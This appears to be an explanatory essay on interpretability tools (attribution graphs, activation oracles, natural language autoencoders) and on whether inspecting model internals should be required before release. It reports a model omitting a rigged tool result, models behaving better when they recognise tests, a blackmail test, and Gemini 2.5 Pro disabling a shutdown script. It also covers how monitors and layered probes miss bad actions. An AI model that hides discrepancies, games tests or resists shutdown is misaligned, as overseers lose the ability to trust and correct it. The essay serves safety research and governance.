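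Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

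Auditors may not always need a replacement model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what MLP neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responded to unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but added the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If these results hold for the largest models, auditors could trace some computations through the model's own neurons and avoid the errors that a transcoder introduces.

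### Activation oracles

An attribution graph takes time and expertise to read. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt containing a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Just after the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaling v to the same length as h:

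new h = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle trains on about a million questions of three kinds, all with answers the researchers already know. The first kind comes from conversations in which a model was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as like a pirate, and the oracle describes the model's tone. The second kind is yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this third kind, because the answer is part of the text. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 chip-hours for one with 70 billion.

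This practice is meant to teach the oracle to read activations in general. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with such extra training, and the word was not in the prompt. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other white-box tool.

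An oracle can answer correctly without having read the model's view of something. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks a user is angry might recover the user's words and judge for itself. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on invented people's favourite foods, sports and so on, then showing them only a name, so that the text alone could not give the answer. The oracles were reading something beyond the prompt, but not reliably. Those for the open models got about 14% of the open-ended questions right, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%.

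Oracles also tend to answer when the activation provides little evidence, and those answers are often wrong. They don't identify which part of the activation led to an answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they know the answers to, and nobody has a set of correct answers about what a model is thinking. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need one. One model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild it accurately.

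Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The original model stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs explaining it. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned matrix and offset turn its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

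If h is the original activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They compare the loss with the loss from always guessing h̄, the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

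Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. The table gives reconstructions of (1, 0). The reconstructions of (0, 1) are the same numbers in reverse order.

| Reconstruction of (1, 0) | Squared distance | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the average | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.84, 0.55) | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| (0.92, 0.38) | 0.15 | 0.70 |
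| (1, 0), exact | 0 | 1 |

Training has two stages, because an untrained verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. For the first stage, the warm start, the researchers cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would most need to track at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model would be tracking, so they may bias the explanations in ways nobody has measured carefully.

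The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high reward more likely. The verbalizer writes several explanations of an activation, and the reward for each is minus its squared reconstruction error. Suppose three explanations receive −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The average is −0.2, so in the version for open models, training makes explanations like the third more likely and explanations like the first less likely. Training also updates the reconstructor to rebuild activations from the same explanations. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from what it produced after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the FVE rose while the text became gibberish.

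The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

An explanation can be false even if the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

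Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two models were communicating in a private code. Translating the explanations into French or shuffling their points lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the explanations contain false statements, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading them for themes and checking the findings by other methods.

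The main advantage of an NLA over an oracle is that the auditor doesn't need to know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA showed references to Russian well before the answer began. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to ask about this, and asking an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker would have suggested an answer.

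NLAs take far more computing power than oracles. Reinforcement learning on a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each reading then requires generating about 500 tokens, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

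To test this, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the edited one gave a direction d, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. As with edits to SAE features, adding only the difference cancels any errors common to both reconstructions.

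At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and used "mouse" and "house" about equally often. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The NLA may have been reading the wrong layer. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had found the planning.

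A simpler explanation of the result is that a direction made from a text full of the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to say "mouse". In a second experiment that addresses this, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's explanations to say that even numbers earned a penalty. Steering with the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than steering with a random one, even though the edit had not added any numbers for the model to repeat. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers tried the same set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

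### The tool that returned 492

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

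The transcript alone does not show where 491 came from, or whether the model meant to mislead the user. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and returned to it afterwards. They also referred to deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it answered, and had not planned to deceive anyone.

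They then made an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. The final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more on the earlier result.

The graph supports the first part of the explanation because it traces the influence of the precomputed answer by a different method. It is much weaker evidence about deception. The conclusion about deception rests mainly on where certain words appeared in the NLA's explanations, and a model could in principle intend to mislead without the NLA detecting it. The graph is also an estimate, so a stronger test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether the model then reported 492, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the digits in 36 + 59.

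### Quick hypotheses and slower tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that investigators generally read an NLA's explanations first to form a hypothesis, then test it with other methods that may take more work. Reading the explanations takes little work only once somebody has trained the NLA. An investigator can then read through a suspicious passage without deciding in advance what to look for, while an attribution graph takes longer to build and interpret.

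The same approach works with the other tools. Suppose a model has 10,000 components that might explain an answer. Activation patching would take 10,000 runs to test them all on one prompt. An auditor could instead rank them with relevance patching, which takes two ordinary runs and one backward calculation, and then test only the top 20 with activation patching. Likewise, an auditor can use an attribution graph to choose which features to suppress in the original model.

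This suits the work that developers now want done. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and now gives more attention to current safety problems. These include investigating why a model misbehaved, where auditors already have a transcript to read.

The second tool can correct a false hypothesis from the first, but it can't supply a hypothesis that the first tool missed. If relevance patching ranks an important component 500th, an auditor who tests only the top 20 won't find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an NLA may also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as a backdoor's trigger, even when other white-box methods can detect it.

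## The case for making internal inspection a condition of release

An investigation that starts from a suspicious transcript can begin only after a model has done something suspicious. People who want inspection before release worry more about models that have behaved well in every test, and think developers should have to look inside such models before releasing them to the public.

### Right for the wrong reasons

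Anthropic compares safety testing to the opening of *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how much they love him. Two know he is judging them and flatter him, while the third answers honestly and loses her share. A developer who scores a model's answers has the same problem, because a high score might come from a sound model or from one that is "right for the wrong reasons", which gives testers the answers they want while pursuing something else.

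In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Good behaviour in tests is compatible with a sound model and with a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.
2. More capable models recognise tests more often, so an unsound model finds it easier to behave well in them.
3. A model's internals provide evidence that does not depend on its outward behaviour.
4. Mistakes about very capable models could be too costly to put right after release.
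5. Developers should therefore inspect a model's internals before release, and release it only if the results are good enough.

Recognising a test can change what a model does. Apollo Research reports an experiment with OpenAI on o3, an older model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Some of o3's good behaviour therefore depended on reasoning that it was in a test.

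The researchers needed to edit o3's written reasoning but did not need its activations. Written reasoning alone may still not be enough for auditors because, according to Lindsey, models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

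Internal evidence might also help with a model that isn't hiding anything. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people who understand a model's workings could in principle deduce what it would do in situations they cannot test. Similarly, opening a watch that is ticking normally may reveal a worn part that will fail next month.

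### Does the evidence fail independently?

The case for requiring internal inspection depends most on the premise that internal evidence still works when behavioural evidence fails. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and that behavioural tests catch 80 of these and pass every sound model. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are flawed, or about 2%.

Now suppose that the flawed models recognise the tests 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The tests catch only 16 of the 100. A model that passes has an 8.5% chance of being flawed (84 in 984), barely below the 10% chance before testing. If an internal inspection catches half of the remaining 84, the chance falls to 4.5%. But if the inspection works only on models that also misbehave in tests, it catches none of the 84, and the condition leaves the chance at 8.5%.

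Safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing its representation of that goal. Apollo Research argues that inspection could still find the goal, because activations are harder to disguise through training than answers are. This is plausible, since developers mostly train on answers, but Apollo offers no experiment comparing the two.

The case for internal inspection would stop being plausible if developers trained models on their internals as well as their behavior. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers hold back from training to check what a model has learned. If a developer trained a model not to trigger a deception probe, the model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to deceive in ways the probe misses. Amodei therefore recommends great caution about training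 production models on interpretability results. He also warns against repeatedly using the same inspection to guide changes to a model's training, because this gradually leaks information about the test into the training.

Even if internal evidence is independent, it may be too weak to base a release decision on. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that its auditing experiment had not shown whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. The argument for a condition establishes that somebody ought to have this evidence, but not that anyone can get it. If nobody can, a strict condition amounts to a ban on release. Some people would accept such a ban for the most capable models, but they would then be arguing for a pause and should defend it as one.

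### Amodei's essay and the 2027 target

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* is probably the best-known statement of the worry behind this view. He wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). A developer would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems found, and scan it again. Amodei expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models.

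Amodei's essay set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", so people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had met the goal. It was also more ambitious than his own forecast, a strong bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

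Amodei, the best-known advocate of scanning models before release, argued for it as good practice and did not want the law to require it. Interpretability was so undeveloped, he wrote, that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, because a lead of even one or two years might give democracies time to improve interpretability tools before building the most powerful systems. Those who want a legal condition can use most of his premises but have to reject his conclusion about the law.

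Anthropic has since said more about using interpretability than about the 2027 target. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, included alignment assessments that would use interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", a lower bar than detecting most problems. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic set a deadline of October 1 and promised to check its methods on intentionally misaligned models.

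In an update on October 19, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. It had also used model organisms to challenge its own arguments, though less than it had intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals work best for alignment. Anthropic did not say in the update whether interpretability had added anything to the behavioural methods, and the 2027 target does not appear in the roadmap.

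The two facts are compatible. Anthropic uses the tools much more than it did when Amodei wrote the essay, and regular use is some evidence that its staff find them helpful. But a tool can appear in every system card without detecting most problems, and nobody can know what share it detects without measuring how many it misses.

### What outside auditors can see

If inspection is to be a condition of release, someone other than the developer probably has to be able to check it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model's guardrails would survive further training. The auditor needs access to the weights, because the way to find out is to train the model further. Diakopoulos adds that the level of access should match the question being asked, and that auditors have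 to weigh it against security, privacy and intellectual property.

Apollo Research now makes the strongest version of this argument. It thinks evaluators should assume that a model is always aware of being in a test and that this affects every black-box result. It asks for the following:

- raw written reasoning, the ability to train the model further, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards
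- activations, by default, whenever somebody can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or is deliberately underperforming
- a way to steer the model so that it treats a test as real use, if the developer has one
- the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it

The last request follows from an experiment Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It weakened the models' internal representations of being in a test and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An outside evaluator with only black-box access could not have repeated the experiment and would have had to take Anthropic's word for the result. Apollo has an interest in the request, since it evaluates models for all the leading developers and would receive the access, but that doesn't weaken the argument about repeating experiments.

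Outside evaluators have had more access than ordinary users in 2026, but developers have granted it voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Raw reasoning can reveal a good deal that a finished answer hides, but it is still text the model wrote.

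In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also had the impression that other, similar behaviours might have gone undetected, and it recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. A reviewer with this impression can recommend that the developer do more work, or do the work itself if it has the necessary access.

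Anthropic has moved towards the second arrangement. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes a September essay in which Amodei explains why outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic's published reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support this, covering who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

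### What laws and company policies require

Current laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risks. When it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) summarised California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as requiring developers to "create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks". The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers (November 2026) reports in "New York RAISE Act". Under a duty to publish a framework, a developer has to inspect a model's internals only if it has promised to do so in that framework.

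Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI". But an independent audit need not be white-box, since an auditor might examine a company's records, procedures and test results without reading any of a model's activations.

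The European code comes closest to mentioning inspection. According to Apollo Research, it requires state-of-the-art evaluations and asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. It also provides for in-house evaluators to have access to activations, though only "as appropriate", and does not require them to inspect the model. The state-of-the-art requirement may eventually matter more, because if models can recognise every behavioural test, a regulator might reasonably decide that an evaluation without internal evidence no longer meets it. Apollo wants official guidelines to clarify what access the requirement implies.

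In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for starting with disclosure. He warns that overly prescriptive laws could impose tests that waste time without improving safety, which he calls "safety theater", and that the backlash would make later laws harder to pass. He wants transparency laws to reveal how serious the risks are, and he accepts that strong evidence of danger would justify strong rules. But he also thinks interpretability is the most likely source of decisive evidence of danger, so a government that waits for that evidence before requiring inspection may be relying on companies to look voluntarily.

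Company policies could set a stricter condition than the law does. Anthropic has argued publicly for interpretability, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or when AI's contribution to research has dramatically sped up progress. The policy does not specify a tool to use or a result that would block a release. The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers receive the company's risk report with few redactions and can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not promise them access to the model's internals.

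The plan is also weaker than it looks. According to a note in the policy, the list containing it only summarises commitments made elsewhere, such as in the roadmap, and Anthropic retired the roadmap's goal for alignment assessments in October. In the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate research, but such goals were never binding. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself calls them "no hard commitments", though the company also accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

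For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The suggested evidence includes monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and signs that they do not tend to deceive. These recommendations do not name interpretability either, so a developer could use internal inspection to supply some of this evidence or try to make the argument without it.

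Pressure for inspection could also come from customers and insurers. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call internal transparency "not optional but a basic requirement for building aligned systems". They imagine certifiers repeating standard interventions on each new version of a model, insurers basing their terms on how robust its safety mechanisms are, and buyers requiring traceability in their contracts. Much of this depends on developers designing models to be readable from the start. Sengupta and colleagues concede that current methods take a lot of expert labour and do not scale to the largest models. They also worry about "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model's internals gives an auditor false confidence.

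### What a workable condition would have to specify

Amodei's objection that nobody knew what a law should ask for was fair in 2025. It is now possible to write a checkable condition, as long as it is narrow. The example below uses steering, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the condition | Too vague to enforce | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is safe | The model does not behave better because it recognises tests |
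| Tool | Interpretability | Weaken the model's evaluation-awareness direction, then weaken unrelated control directions by the same amount |
| Pass mark | No serious concerns | The first change raises misbehaviour by less than 2 percentage points more than the control changes do |
| Checker | A qualified expert | A named outside evaluator who can steer the model and publish the result |

The pass mark also determines how much testing is needed. If a model misbehaves in about 5% of tests, the difference between two sets of 100 tests will typically vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, which is too much for a 2-point limit. With 1,000 tests in each set, it will vary by about 1 point. The evaluator would also need to show that the method catches planted flaws of this kind, since a direction that doesn't capture evaluation awareness would let every model pass.

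A model that met this condition could still have a backdoor, or behave badly whether or not it was being tested. A regulator would need a separate condition for each risk, and might lack good tools for some of them.

Anthropic's experience testing for dangerous capabilities suggests that agreeing on pass marks will be hard. Its earlier policy tied stricter safeguards to capability levels fixed in advance, but Anthropic found these levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. By the time laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. Readings of a model's internals are at least as open to interpretation, and a developer under commercial pressure will tend to choose the interpretation that suits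 it. This is a reason to fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

A release condition would also have to limit retries. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing an inspection by luck. If the developer makes small changes after each failure and tries again, the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 67%. Amodei's comparison with a test set suggests keeping some of the inspection methods secret from the people who train the model.

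The evaluator must also be able to show which model passed. Audrey Tang, who was involved in setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that a model can change while its name stays the same. Tang proposes that developers publish a hash for each version, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of the tests and deposit a copy of the model for later checks.

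"Release" also needs defining. According to Anthropic's policy, sabotage is currently most likely to be a concern with models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those models may be able to influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. If the condition applied only to public release, a developer could use a model heavily in-house for months before anyone had to inspect it.

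## The case for treating internal inspection as one source of evidence

A pass mark for an inspection makes sense only if the inspection is reliable enough to base a release decision on. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will be. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In May 2025, prompted by Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability, he published an argument against that view. He still wants people to inspect models, but as one of several layers of protection.

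Nanda sets a high bar for "highly reliable", perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that any current method will meet it for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He is more hopeful about the powerful systems that will come before superintelligence, for which a flawed tool could still be very useful.

### Why Nanda doubts that inspection can be decisive

Interpretability tools are imperfect. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately, and the labels given to their features can be wrong. Nanda adds that models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and partly learned patterns. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part because it is an important ability, but he can't be sure.

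A clear result can have more than one explanation. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome. This suggested that the edit had replaced the stored fact, but it might only have added a much stronger association with Rome and left the old fact in place. Later work supported the second explanation. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. An auditor checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge needs to distinguish removal from suppression, because suppressed knowledge is easier to recover.

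Nanda also argues that researchers have no ground truth to check their tools against, because nobody has a correct account of what a large model computes. They rely instead on substitutes, such as how accurately a tool rebuilds activations. Model organisms help, but researchers know the right answer only for the flaw they planted.

It is also very hard to prove that something is absent. Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception, since the deception might be in the part nobody had understood. A developer who understood 99.9% of a model could in principle run only that part, but current replacement models are nowhere near accurate enough. A reconstruction can also carry information that its labels don't mention, so the developer might copy the deception too. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that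 a model is misaligned, but he thinks failing to show this is little evidence that the model is aligned.

Nanda accepts that black-box methods have serious limits too, since models can recognise tests and pretend to be obedient. He objects that people treat these flaws as a reason to trust only interpretability, which has equally deep flaws. He also thinks black-box methods could be improved. Testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that it concludes the model is not being tested, question many copies of the model separately and look for contradictions, or set traps that tempt a scheming model to act.

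The argument from error is less secure than it was in 2025. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when later design improvements were used with the same model size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

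If he is right, auditors could avoid the errors that come from rebuilding activations with a second network. They would still have trouble proving that a behaviour is absent, because "most neurons" leaves some out and a behaviour can depend on many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A disposition to deceive may be spread across at least as many neurons as a fact is.

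Nanda is not very confident in his forecast. He says he can't predict what huge numbers of AI systems working on interpretability might achieve.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By the time of the interview, Nanda had come to see interpretability as offering a large chance of a medium benefit, rather than a small chance of an enormous one. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". In December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced a similar change for their team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

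The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Under its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a safety problem and then find a proxy task they can measure on today's models to track progress on it. They try the simplest methods first, whether or not those methods use the model's internals.

The change came partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For months the researchers improved how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but they could not tell how useful the improvement was. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

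The team's main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the method was simple. The direction came from the difference between a prompt describing a test and one describing a conversation with a real user.

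Access to the internals helped here by partly repairing a behavioural test, without requiring a full account of the model. But the result depended on which direction the researchers chose. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to commit blackmail. A developer who chose one of those could have reported in good faith that the model passed.

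In another case, the team didn't need to inspect the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When they told it shutdown took priority, it always complied.

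In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that every method has faults and that it no longer expects white-box methods to be more rigorous. The team now thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove explanations and combining several kinds of evidence. The shutdown case was fairly easy, though, because the model wrote down the reasoning that explained its behaviour.

Newer models may put less of their reasoning in writing. In May 2025, Nanda thought that monitoring written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. In December 2026, Lindsey argued that the growth of unwritten reasoning makes monitoring activations more urgent. If written reasoning becomes less informative, internal evidence should count for more, even if it is no more reliable than before.

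### How much a second method adds

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 bad models, and that a developer holds back any model that either the tests or an internal inspection flags. A bad model then gets through only if both methods miss it:

share missed by both = share the tests miss × share of those that the inspection also misses

| Internal inspection | Bad models it misses by itself, out of 100 | Bad models both methods miss, out of 100 |
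|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the tests' errors | 20 | 4 |
| Errors partly shared with the tests | 20 | 12 |
| Errors on exactly the same models | 20 | 20 |
| Less accurate, but with independent errors | 60 | 12 |

Internal inspection adds to testing when it catches bad models that the tests miss. An inspection that misses only 20% of bad models adds nothing if the tests miss the same ones. If its errors overlap less with those of the tests, an inspection that misses 60% can be as useful as a far more accurate one. This is why Nanda thinks interpretability can be worth having even when it is no more accurate than other methods.

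However, independent errors produce more false alarms to investigate. If each method wrongly flags 10% of sound models, the two together wrongly flag 19% if their errors are independent, but only 10% if they flag the same models.

A portfolio of enough independent methods could in theory be extremely reliable. Five methods that each miss 20% of bad models would together miss about 0.03%, well within Nanda's 99.9% standard if one treats it as a catch rate. But if 1% of bad models can defeat every method, adding more methods cannot bring the share missed below 1%.

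Using one check to decide when to run another can miss more bad actions than either check would alone. Nanda suggests using probes, which need little compute, as a first layer of monitoring, with more intensive checks when a probe raises an alarm. If a probe misses 20% of bad actions and the second check misses 20% of those it sees, the system catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and misses 36%, because the second check never examines the actions the probe missed. To avoid this, developers would have to set the probe to raise many more alarms.

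Internal inspection and behavioural tests are likely to make somewhat different errors. Nanda told Wiblin that if he were locked in a room planning an escape, a good brain scan would be much harder to evade than somebody reading his notebook. Models also get little feedback on whether they have evaded an internal tool, so they have little chance to learn how.

But the errors of behavioural tests and internal inspection probably overlap as well. If a model recognises a test and simply behaves well, its activations may contain no deceptive plan for an inspection to find. Steering the model away from recognising the test may help, but only if the auditor has found the direction in its activations that represents this recognition. Auditors may also overlook a kind of misbehaviour, and so neither test for it nor build a probe for it.

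Auditing experiments can measure the overlap, but they need many flawed models to do it well. Suppose researchers try both methods on 100 model organisms. The tests miss 20, and the inspection misses 4 of those 20, as one would expect if the errors were independent. But with only 20 models in that group, the inspection's true miss rate on models the tests miss could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The combined miss rate could therefore be from about 1% to 9%, even if the planted flaws are like natural ones.

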